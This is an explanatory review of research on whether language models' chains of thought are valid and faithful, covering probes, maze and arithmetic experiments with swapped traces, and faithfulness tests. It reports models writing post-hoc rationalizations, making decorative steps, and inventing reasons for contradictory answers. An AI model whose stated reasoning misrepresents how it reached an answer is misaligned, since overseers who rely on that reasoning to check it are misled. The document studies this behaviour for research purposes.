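A more basic difficulty is that a probe can read information the model never uses, just as a doctor can learn from a patient's blood pressure without the patient knowing it. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often continued after reaching a right answer, and that stopping them when the probe predicted with high confidence that an answer was correct reduced token use by up to 24% without reducing accuracy. They conclude that reasoning models encode information about correctness but don't fully use it.

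In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a signal that a model does use. They trained a small model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model tries combinations and labels each failure "not 28". When it reaches 40 × 14 / 20, it writes "this works" and stops.

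The researchers then disabled parts of the network called attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Disabling just three of the 576 heads almost always made the model reject correct solutions and continue searching. Disabling three heads at random had no comparable effect. So whether the model stopped depended on a comparison with the target.

This is causal evidence of a process that checks for success and acts on the result. But the check is very simple, because the question contains the target and the model only has to compare two numbers. A question like "What is 47 × 36?" doesn't contain the answer. When Lee and colleagues tried similar changes on a more general DeepSeek model, it often rejected a correct solution at first, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. This suggests that other parts of the network also contribute to checking.

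Phan and colleagues obtained a causal result on a wider range of problems. They compared the hidden states of models that had silently recovered from a planted error with those of models that had no error to recover from. Adding the average difference to a model's hidden states made it better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made it worse. This difference also promotes words such as "wrongly" and "Wait", so part of the effect may be a general tendency to object, which can cause errors, as it did on the materials science questions.

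If a simple check is enough for a regulating aim, then both the Countdown model and a thermostat have one. To show that a language model has an aim more like the one McHugh and Way describe, researchers would need evidence that it uses the same signal of correctness across many subjects, and that this signal controls which steps it takes.

### What would it be for a model to try?

A represented aim, such as the pupil's, is harder to establish in a language model. The model may write, "I need the product of 47 and 36, so I'll split 36 into 30 and 6." That sentence would be good evidence of a pupil's aim, but it is weaker evidence of a model's, because solutions often begin this way and pretraining would favour the sentence even if the model had no such aim. Vermaire would also require the model to represent splitting the number as a means to the right answer, which the experiments above don't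 show. The Countdown model uses its target, but that target is a number, not the goal of being correct.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a weaker sense of "trying" that doesn't require attitudes. They start from the idea that a person can do something if trying would lead her to succeed. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. These conditions include the wording of the request. They call this the conditional analysis of model abilities.

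They need the condition about trying because a model can give the right answer by coincidence. If a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the answer 57 is correct, but we can't learn from it whether the model can add. Their test is to change the question. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, while replacing "What is" with "What is the sum of" should not. Here the model would still output 57 after the first change, so it was following the instruction instead of trying to add. An evaluator should disregard such answers and calculate the success rate from the rest.

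On this view, a model can also aim at correctness and fail. Suppose it answers 1682 for 47 × 36, when the correct answer is 1692. If its answers change when the numbers change and are mostly correct, but stay the same when the question is reworded, then it was probably trying to multiply and made a slip.

The same test applies to the steps. The product of 94 and 18 is also 1692, so a model that aimed only at this answer could reuse its earlier steps, while one that aimed at correct steps would have to write new ones, such as 94 × 10 = 940 and 94 × 8 = 752.

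The test about changing the question isn't quite enough. A model that always gave the true product minus ten, like the cheating bookkeeper, would pass it, because its answer would change when the numbers changed but not when only the wording did. Yet "it gives the product minus ten" explains its answers better than "it tries to multiply and keeps failing". Harding and Sharadin's underlying idea handles deliberate errors better than their test does. They accept that several explanations may fit a model's behaviour, and that researchers may have to intervene on its internal states to choose between them.

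Even an ordinary calculator tries in this sense, although it never corrects itself and has no goal. This isn't a problem for Harding and Sharadin, because they want to know what models can do, and they say that nothing depends on whether this deserves the name "trying". It matters a great deal for McHugh and Way's question, because a model can try to multiply in this sense without having the kind of aim that they think makes calculation count as reasoning.

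### Indifference, caring and judgment

Some philosophers think that language models don't aim at truth in any sense that matters. In *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt distinguishes liars from bullshitters. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply this distinction to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They argue that a chatbot's falsehoods are neither lies nor hallucinations, because the program is designed to produce convincing text and has no concern for truth. They call text produced without concern for truth "soft" bullshit, and reserve "hard" bullshit for cases where the speaker also intends to mislead people about his purpose.

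This is a fair description of the pretraining loss, which favors a common falsehood over a rare truth. It fits less well when engineers reward right answers, because a convincing wrong answer then gets no reward. But an outcome reward doesn't depend on whether the steps are true, so Hicks, Humphries and Slater could still say that a trace like B is bullshit with a correct answer at the end.

It's also odd to call something indifferent if it has no attitudes at all. Nobody says that a calculator bullshits, although it doesn't care about truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that a chatbot that isn't an agent is at least a "bullshit machine", since it produces text designed to look like the work of someone who cares about truth. The charge then depends on what the machine is designed to do. A model whose makers reward each valid step would be much closer to a calculator.

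John Haugeland raised a more general objection in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), where he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In his later work, he explains why this might matter for thinking as well as for feeling. On his account, someone who thinks about the world has to be committed to getting it right. If two of her results can't both be true, she has to find out what went wrong.

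If caring means having feelings about the outcome, this demands too much, since a bored pupil can still calculate 47 × 36. But Haugeland's point about incompatible results is harder to dismiss. Phan and colleagues' R1 model concluded that the answer was $20 but gave $18, and did not address the contradiction. A person who did that and saw nothing to explain would not seem to be thinking seriously about the problem. Qwen3-4B, which often went back and corrected the chain, comes closer to meeting Haugeland's demand, at least in its behaviour. He would probably reply that correcting a contradiction isn't the same as being committed to avoiding one. The difference would then have to be detectable, perhaps in how persistently the model looked for the source of a contradiction it couldn't easily correct.

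Brian Cantwell Smith, who builds on Haugeland, grants that computers are extremely good at what he calls "reckoning". In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he contrasts reckoning with "judgment", which is deliberation by someone who takes responsibility for how her thoughts fit the world. She has to know that the world is different from her representation of it and be ready to give up the representation if the two conflict.

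Suppose 47 children are going on a trip in minibuses that each seat 14. Dividing 47 by 14 gives about 3.36, and a program that ordered 3.36 minibuses would have reckoned correctly but shown poor judgment. A language model will usually output 4, since its training data contains many similar problems. Smith wouldn't consider that enough for judgment, because the model might still not grasp that there are actual children who could be left behind.

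Smith's distinction is more convincing for planning the trip than for doing the sum. Multiplying 47 by 36 is reckoning, and people do it without thinking about anything beyond the numbers. If reasoning always required judgment in his sense, a logic student who worked out that Tibbles is a fish wouldn't be reasoning, since she isn't concerned with any real cat. Smith may be right about what it takes to be trusted with decisions in the world, but a process could lack that judgment and still try to get its next line right.

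## Do language models need correct steps to reach correct answers?

An outcome reward strengthens any steps that lead to a right answer, so a model could learn steps that are invalid but still help it. Researchers have tested for this by deliberately giving models wrong, irrelevant or meaningless steps and checking how this affected the answers.

### Wrong examples and rows of dots

The first experiments changed the worked examples in a prompt. In 2023, Boshi Wang and colleagues gave models examples whose steps were wrong. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), these examples kept most of the benefit of correct ones, as long as the steps were relevant and in a sensible order.

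A model that can already do arithmetic may learn little from the examples except to write out steps, and those steps may be correct. Kojima and colleagues got a similar improvement with the prompt "Let's think step by step" and no examples.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained models to write dots in place of reasoning steps. On one task, deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero (3SUM), the dots worked almost as well as written steps. The network does more calculation at every token, so a row of dots lets it test more combinations, and no test depends on the result of another. The dots don't seem to replace ordinary chains of thought, in which each step uses the one before.

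The dots that Wei and colleagues tried in 2022 didn't help, but nobody had trained that model to use them. Learning to use filler takes detailed guidance during training, as Wang and Reid (2026) note in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*

### A search through the wrong maze

Dots don't mislead anyone, because they don't look like reasoning. It would be more troubling if steps that looked like reasoning about a problem helped a model despite being unrelated to the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University tested this possibility in *Beyond Semantics*. They used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid and a standard search method called A*, because steps in ordinary English are hard to check.

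A* keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored. It always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the number of moves from the start to that cell and h is the distance from there to the goal, ignoring walls. If the goal is at (2, 5), a cell at (1, 4) has h = 1 + 1 = 2. The trace has a line for each cell that the search adds to the list and another for each cell that it explores. A program can replay these lines and reject a trace that enters a wall, explores a cell that isn't on the list or finds a different path from the one in the answer.

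The researchers trained a network with about 380 million weights from scratch, using only 500,000 examples that each consisted of a maze, a correct A* trace and the path. They generated the mazes with Wilson's algorithm, which produces corridors without loops. On new mazes of this kind, the model found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths followed a valid trace. A second model, trained on grids with randomly placed walls, solved 56.2% of new grids of that kind, and 81.1% of those solutions had valid traces.

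Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a correct answer is not a reliable sign of a valid trace. But their test is strict, since one bad line among thousands of tokens makes a trace invalid, and 97.7% is a fairly close connection. The connection was much looser on problems harder than those in training. Another model, trained on traces of up to 3,500 tokens, solved 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and only about half of those solutions had valid traces.

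The more surprising experiment kept each maze with its path but shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with a search through a different maze. This is like training a pupil to answer "What is 58 × 23?" by writing out the working for 47 × 36 and then giving 1334, the right answer to 58 × 23.

On Wilson mazes, the model trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%, slightly more than the model trained on correct ones. A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0%. On random-wall grids, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces. The models trained on swapped traces produced no valid traces. Repeating the random-wall experiment with different initial weights gave the same ranking.

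Training paired traces with mazes at random, so it didn't teach the model to put information about the current maze into its trace. The benefit must therefore come from something other than working through the problem in the trace. The extra tokens may have allowed hidden calculation, as the dots did, or learning to predict searches may have taught the network about grids in general. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

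Mixing correct and swapped traces led to lower accuracy than using either kind alone. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped and 60.0% with three quarters swapped. With all of them swapped, accuracy was at least as high as with correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct.

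They then trained the models further with DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, which compares several attempts at each problem. The model trained on correct traces of random-wall grids improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The corresponding Wilson model also improved, but its traces stayed about as valid as before. So rewarding answers can make steps worse even in a model previously trained only on correct ones, though it doesn't always.

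### Long traces and hard-to-read traces

DeepSeek's chains of thought grew longer as its model improved, and many people took this as a sign that the model was thinking harder. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on a model trained on correct traces of A* solving Wilson mazes. The number of operations A* needs to solve a maze exactly measures its difficulty.

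In the first test, the model solved 5 of 100 grids that had no walls. On some of the easiest grids, it kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit without producing a path.

On new Wilson mazes, harder problems got longer traces. Valmeekam and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean that difficulty and trace length put the mazes in the same order. On random-wall grids, the correlation was 0.02. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much calculation it needs. This is convincing for their model, since empty grids were very different from the mazes it was trained on.

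In models with broader training, trace length may indicate how an attempt is going, even if it doesn't measure the difficulty of the problem. Wang and Reid sampled answers from pretrained models and found that a model's longer traces tended to come from its harder and less successful attempts. Kambhampati and colleagues give another reason to interpret length cautiously. They argue that DeepSeek's kind of training encourages longer traces whether or not the extra text is useful, because every token gets an equal share of the final reward.

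Readability is another quality that people might expect useful steps to have. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about which events in a passage overlapped in time. They used four kinds of trace:

- DeepSeek-R1's own chains of thought;
- short summaries of those chains;
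- explanations that another model wrote afterwards;
- correct steps that a program generated from the relevant facts.

R1's chains produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, while the program's correct steps helped least. The researchers also asked 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, to rate the traces out of 5. R1's chains scored 3.46 on whether people could follow each step without confusion, and the program's steps scored 4.84. People also found R1's chains the most tiring to read.

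The most useful training text was the hardest for people to follow, but that doesn't make it invalid. A mathematician's rough notes can be correct and helpful to her but unreadable to anyone else. The researchers had selected R1's chains for their correct answers, and the ratings don't measure how many of the steps were true.

Kambhampati and colleagues report that, in a related study from the same laboratory, pretrained models sometimes answered questions better after training on incorrect steps with correct answers than after training on correct steps. According to Puduppully and colleagues, correct step-by-step traces in that study led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems.

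### School arithmetic that a program can check

An A* trace records a search and isn't much like an argument. Puduppully and colleagues, who include some of the maze researchers, therefore turned to iGSM, a collection of artificial word problems. A program generates each problem and specifies which quantities every step should use.

In a typical iGSM problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). To count a manatee's organs, the model should add 21 and 18. Numbers in iGSM start again from 0 after 22, so the total is 16 instead of 39. Adding the number of manatees to the number of ilea gives the same total, but the checker rejects that step because it uses the wrong quantity.

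The researchers trained small networks of 124 million weights from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. A model trained only on correct traces got 98.8% of the 15-operation problems right, and almost all of those right answers had valid traces. It got 58.0% of the 23-operation problems right, but 31.6% of those right answers had invalid traces. Training for twice as long barely changed either figure.

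A trace can contain a bad step and still reach the right answer. Of the 750 invalid traces that came with right answers at 23 operations, 352 broke the format so badly that the checker couldn't read them. In another 377, a step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of these, the mistake left the result unchanged, as in the manatee example, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. None of the 750 contained an arithmetic mistake, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic could easily think the whole solution was sound.

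Puduppully and colleagues also damaged the training traces by shuffling the words and numbers in the opening sentences. With about 10% of the sentences shuffled, the model did as well as the one trained on clean traces, even on the longest problems, although none of its traces passed the check. With 30% shuffled, it still solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 24.7% for a model trained without traces.

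Unlike the swapped mazes, these scrambled traces still contained information about the problem being solved. If someone scrambles "47 × 30 = 1410" into "= 30 1410 × 47", the line is no longer a valid step, but the next line can still use the number 1410. Most of each trace was also intact. The result shows that a useful trace needn't be grammatical, but it isn't evidence that the trace could be about a different problem.

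When the researchers swapped traces between arithmetic problems, the results were much worse than with mazes. The model correctly answered nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 19.9% of those with 15. Always answering 0 would have scored about 15%, because multiplication by zero is common in iGSM.

Puduppully and colleagues also questioned an earlier argument that models trained on iGSM plan ahead. Tian Ye and colleagues had noticed that their models calculated only the quantities they needed, but the traces used to train those models contained no unnecessary steps either. When Puduppully's team trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

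They then asked the original model about a different quantity in the same problem. It sometimes still calculated values that only the old question needed. At 20 operations, unnecessary steps appeared in 3.7% of its correct solutions, up from 0.4%, and in 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant facts. These increases suggest that the model partly relies on how questions are usually posed. Still, more than 90% of its correct solutions contained only the steps the new question required, which is hard to explain if the model could not select relevant steps.

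### Does the content matter after all?

Wang and Reid's study from June 2026 seems to contradict the maze experiments. They sampled many answers to the same questions from 25 pretrained models, then paired solutions that followed the same plan but differed in length, with one at least 50% longer than the other. If extra tokens help simply by letting the network do more computation, the longer solutions should be correct more often.

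For 13 models trained for reasoning by various groups, longer solutions to a set of 500 mathematics problems were right about half a percentage point less often than shorter ones. For a group of models trained on R1's output, longer solutions were right about two points more often. Some models without reasoning training gained more from length on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, including one that gained almost eight points. The researchers had other language models label the extra text without telling them which solution was right. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference, but checks of a result were more common when the longer solution did better.

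In a second experiment, four models received short and long versions of the same steps, with every number blanked out, and had to give the answer. Lengthening the steps helped more than it did when fewer numbers were hidden, typically about three times as much on arithmetic problems. Meaningless filler of the same length gave none of this benefit. The models had to recalculate the numbers, and a fuller description of the method apparently helped them do so.

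This is good evidence that pretrained models use the content of the text they are given, but it has limits. Two language models judged whether two solutions followed the same plan, and their judgments led to different conclusions about whether length helped the models without reasoning training. More importantly, Wang and Reid compared longer and shorter versions of the same content, so they didn't test whether false content would have worked as well.

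The content of the steps may also matter even if the English wording does not. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports experiments on multiplication and on dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from stored answers to smaller problems. Removing everything except the numbers and symbols from the steps had little effect on accuracy. When multiplying 47 by 36, for example, a model could omit the explanation as long as it kept the partial products, 1410 and 282. Replacing each intermediate number with a single special token that means nothing to a human reader improved accuracy on the largest multiplications but reduced it on dynamic programming problems with larger numbers.

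*State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that the tokens a network has written must carry whatever information it needs to continue its calculation, because it keeps no separate memory between one token and the next. A word such as "therefore" could store information useful to the network that differs from the word's meaning in English. On this view, a network may need the steps to reach its answer even if they mislead people who read them.

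### Why do the results differ?

The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training without steps, with correct traces and with swapped traces. The first three rows come from Valmeekam and colleagues, and the last two from Puduppully and colleagues.

| Task and model | No steps | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, small model trained from scratch | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
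| Wilson mazes, pretrained Qwen3-8B | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Mazes with long corridors, pretrained Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Arithmetic, up to 15 operations, small model trained from scratch | 87.6 | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| Arithmetic, exactly 15 operations, same small model | 24.7 | 98.8 | 19.9 |

Swapped traces beat both alternatives only in the first row. In the other four, they did slightly worse than no steps. Training Qwen3-8B on swapped traces greatly improved on the untrained model's 1.3%, but training on paths alone improved on it just as much. Valmeekam and colleagues cite the first improvement when they describe their Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with their main findings. The swapped traces did Qwen3-8B little harm, but correct traces did much better on the long-corridor mazes.

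The task explains part of the difference. In a 15-operation problem, many calculations depend on earlier results, and a network can do only a limited number of successive calculations before it has to write a token. A network that writes down 21 can use it in the next round of calculation, whereas one that writes a number from another problem has to do everything internally, which works for four operations but not for 15. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar mazes require less successive calculation, because they change the arrangement of the walls but not the size of the grid. The limit on successive calculations also fits the result with dots, which were a good substitute when the calculations didn't depend on each other.

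Training from scratch probably matters too. A new network hasn't yet learned what text means, so it can learn to treat a search through the wrong maze as preparation. A pretrained model has already learned from billions of sentences that the next line usually follows from the last ones. That may be why filler didn't help the models Wang and Reid tested, though they also hadn't trained those models to use it.

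The effect of model size is harder to assess. Qwen3-8B, which has about 20 times as many weights as the small maze model, solved nearly all the Wilson mazes without any steps, so a trace could improve its accuracy very little. It may also have seen maze problems in pretraining. The two models also differed in their training data and the wording of their traces, so we can't attribute the change to size alone.

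Puduppully and colleagues didn't test any pretrained models, but they cite two studies in which such models lost accuracy as problems grew longer. In one, training on school problems with one extra clause didn't prepare a model for problems with two. Both studies marked only final answers, so we can't tell from them whether the steps went wrong first.

### Retrieval or reasoning?

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude from the experiments that people should stop treating a model's intermediate text as a record of thought, and should judge an answer by checking the answer itself. They argue that when the text does make sense to a reader, this may be an accident of training on human writing, so nobody should rely on it.

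In place of "thinking", they tentatively propose that the intermediate text is an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. If T is a task and A is the added text, A is useful when

P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

This inequality can hold when A is unreadable or false, but also when A is reasoning. The pupil is more likely to write 1692 once she has 1410 and 282 in front of her, so her working is a useful addition in the same sense. Valid steps, swapped traces and dots can all satisfy the inequality, but the proposal doesn't explain how each of them helps.

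Kambhampati gave Quanta Magazine a more specific hypothesis, which he calls "approximate retrieval". It lies between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares the intermediate text to words that a person mumbles to jog her memory. The words needn't describe how she remembers, as long as they bring something useful to mind. On this hypothesis, models would do well in mathematics and programming because huge numbers of attempts in those fields can be checked during training, which gives the models many reliable patterns to piece together.

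This fits how trace lengths and validity deteriorated on unfamiliar problems. One of Kambhampati's arguments for it is weaker. He thinks a model is unlikely to work through a problem step by step before answering, because that is much harder than guessing the solution. In iGSM the steps made the task far easier, raising accuracy on problems with 15 operations from 24.7% to 98.8%. Each step is a small calculation, whereas guessing the answer means doing all of them at once.

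Bubeck told the magazine that he would put the word "scientific" in "big, big air quotes" when describing critical papers from the summer of 2025. He specifically objected to *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper that reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on some puzzles. Bubeck called the results "wrong" and blamed a quirk in how older, now outdated models were trained. He said GPT-5.5 and later models don't have the problem, and he thought it would be interesting to run the tests again.

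Bubeck's reply doesn't address the maze experiments, though he may well be right about the puzzles. Apple's results were about whether models get the right answer, while the experiments with swapped traces were about whether right answers depend on valid steps. A model that solved every puzzle could still write invalid steps. Bubeck also maintains that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, and he invited people to look at the chain of thought behind its solution to a famous geometry problem in May 2026. But OpenAI had published only a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so outsiders couldn't check the original steps.

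Kambhampati's group can check every line of the step-by-step text because it uses small models and artificial tasks. But all the researchers who spoke to the magazine accepted that findings on small, open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones.

### From useful steps to reasoning

The swapped mazes show that training can produce steps that help a model reach correct answers without being valid. One clear case is enough to show this, however small the model. In such a case, the steps can have the function of leading to right answers, but not of being correct about the problem. They aren't reasoning about the maze in the question, any more than the actor's lines would be reasoning about 58 × 23. Any reasoning about that maze would take place inside the network.

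It also doesn't follow that valid steps aren't reasoning. Suppose the pupil trained to write the working for the wrong sum usually gets the right answer. We would conclude that she must be doing the multiplication some other way, but we would have no reason to doubt that a classmate who writes 1410 and 282, and then adds them, is calculating.

Models trained on correct traces and models trained on swapped traces may reach their answers by different methods. The arithmetic results suggest that they sometimes do, since only the models trained on correct or lightly scrambled traces could handle long problems. Researchers must change a particular model's valid steps and see whether its answer changes with them to find out whether it uses those steps.

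## Does the answer depend on the steps the model wrote?

Suppose a teacher suspects that the pupil got 1692 from a friend and made up the working afterwards. He could ask for her answer when she has written only the first line, or change 1410 to 1510 while she is out of the room and see what total she writes. Researchers run similar tests on language models. They call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that its steps match the process that produced the answer. If a model writes steps to fit an answer it has already reached on other grounds, they call the steps post-hoc rationalization.

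Several of the standard tests date from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tried them on an Anthropic model with 175 billion weights. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, using chains of thought that averaged about four sentences.

### Cutting the chain short

The simplest test is to cut a chain off and ask for the answer immediately, as Yu and colleagues did with their puzzles. When Lanham and colleagues tried this, the chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

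A chain can change answers without improving them much. On a set of logic questions, writing steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet answers depended on the chain more than they did on any other set except algebra. Model size also mattered. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after writing steps more often than the larger model did. In a separate test on addition, models of the same size depended less on their steps when the sums were easier.

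In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to the much longer chains of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. At many points in each chain, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: by making the model answer immediately, by training a probe to read the answer from its hidden states, and by asking another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

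On exam questions that mostly require recall, the first two methods were accurate from the start, long before the answer could be read from the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe and the reader of the text improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on the exam questions and only 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227, so that model probably wrote some of its text on the science questions after it had an answer, too.

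Passages of backtracking or sudden realization also occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. So a "wait" in these models is often a sign of real uncertainty somewhere in the response. But the results were inconsistent on whether the prediction shifted at the same moment as the text.

An early answer that matches the final one does not necessarily mean that the model ignored the later steps. With four options, a model may guess correctly and then use the rest of the chain to check its guess, as a pupil might estimate a product before working it out. Cutting the chain short shows what the model would have answered with less text, but not necessarily how it reached its answer with the full text. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models mostly gave the same answer with and without steps when they strongly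 favoured that answer from the beginning, but that unfaithful chains were more common when the initial preference was weak. The test may therefore identify the wrong chains as unfaithful.

### Planting a mistake or changing the wording

A second test puts an error into one step and lets the model continue. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%. 6% wasn't one of the answer options, so the model chose 4.67%.

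The model clearly used the false number. But its final choice didn't follow from the altered chain either, because 7.2% was also an option and is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. A changed answer shows that a step had an effect, but researchers also have to check whether the step supports the new answer.

An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the chain, or it may have processed the chain and detected the error. Either explanation could fit the DeepSeek-R1 models that Phan and colleagues tested, which often gave the right answer after a wrong chain without mentioning the mistake.

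Paraphrasing tests whether a model encodes useful information in its choice of words or punctuation. Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the chains without seeing the questions, and accuracy hardly changed on almost all the tasks, so the benefit didn't depend on the exact wording. The paraphrases kept the numbers and names, though, so this doesn't prove that the model followed the argument. The model also predates the reasoning models that companies train to write long chains, and those chains might contain more information that only the model can use.

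### How much does each step matter?

Even if an answer depends on a chain as a whole, many of its steps may do nothing. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, give each step a "True-Thinking Score". They slightly alter the numbers in the step, make the model answer immediately, and measure how much less or more probable its original answer becomes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

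score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|).

Suppose a model writes the step 47 × 6 = 282 before answering 1692. With the first line intact, it gives 1692 a probability of 98% after the correct step and 90% after an altered one. With the first line altered, the probabilities are 60% and 20%. The effects are 0.08 and 0.40, and the score is their average, 0.24. The second measurement matters because a model that could reach the answer without the step might still rely on it when the other lines were unreliable.

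Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, which means it changes the probability of the answer by at most half a percentage point on average. On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Quanta Magazine was citing this study when it reported that 30% to 60% of "thinking steps" had little causal effect. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, and in some the model seemed to check its work.

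The researchers could also delete the lowest-scoring half of the steps without losing much accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps. They then trained a model on the shortened chains. Its average chain on the mathematics problems fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. The paper incorrectly gives the reduction as 66%.

These results show that the chains contain a lot of spare text, but they probably overstate how much of it was useless when the model wrote it. The score measures a step's effect on an answer given immediately after that step. If a model can't yet answer after writing 47 × 30 = 1410, altering that line will barely change the probability of 1692, even though the last line depends on it. This may partly explain why later steps tended to score higher. Deleting steps from a finished chain has a similar weakness. Once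 the model has written 1410 + 282 = 1692, a researcher can remove both products without changing the answer, but the model may have needed them to write that line.

Some low-scoring steps did contain information the model could have used. Zhao and colleagues found that adding a particular pattern to a model's hidden states could make it use a checking step it had previously not used, and so correct an earlier error.

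### When the test changes the result

At Brown University, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, asked whether planting an error changes the very process that researchers want to measure. They used sums of two three-digit numbers and a smaller open model from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B. To add 111 and 435, for instance, the model splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5 and writes

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.

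The researchers changed a digit, for example turning "511 + 30 =" into "611 + 30 =", and looked at what the model wrote next. The model should write 641 if it uses the altered number and 541 if it gets the result some other way. Across 256 sums and five kinds of step, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final total from the previous line, it gave the original total about half the time.

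This may not show that the model often had the answer already, because it usually corrected the error when the researchers let it continue writing. In 60 continuations that they read themselves, the model openly corrected the error in 73.3% and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In most of the rest, it either wrote the correct answer despite the error or made the error harmless. In one case, where the altered chain for 252 + 175 began by adding 500, it subtracted 325 to reach 427.

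Kang and colleagues also tested whether the model had started to avoid the altered number. A model's attention heads can give some earlier tokens more weight than others. The researchers recorded these weights on sums without errors, then forced the model to use them on sums with an altered digit. For one of the addition steps, this raised the share of answers that followed the altered number from 21.1% to 73.3%. Weights recorded on other sums with errors gave only 14.7%, so the increase didn't come merely from replacing the weights.

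The same step therefore seems mostly unnecessary or mostly necessary, depending on the test. The higher figure is probably closer to what happens in an undisturbed chain, because it comes from the model's normal pattern of attention. This isn't certain, because forcing a network to behave in a particular way can also activate connections it doesn't normally use. The experiment also used only one simple task, so it doesn't show that the decorative steps in longer mathematical chains would matter too.

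### Asking the opposite question

Researchers can leave the chain alone and change the question instead. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Answering yes to both, or no to both, is a contradiction.

One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126.

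Either argument might seem plausible on its own, but a model that actually decided by hemisphere would have answered yes to the second question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was much less accurate on one version and its mistakes matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short allowance for thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with a much longer allowance, sometimes inventing reasons to answer questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

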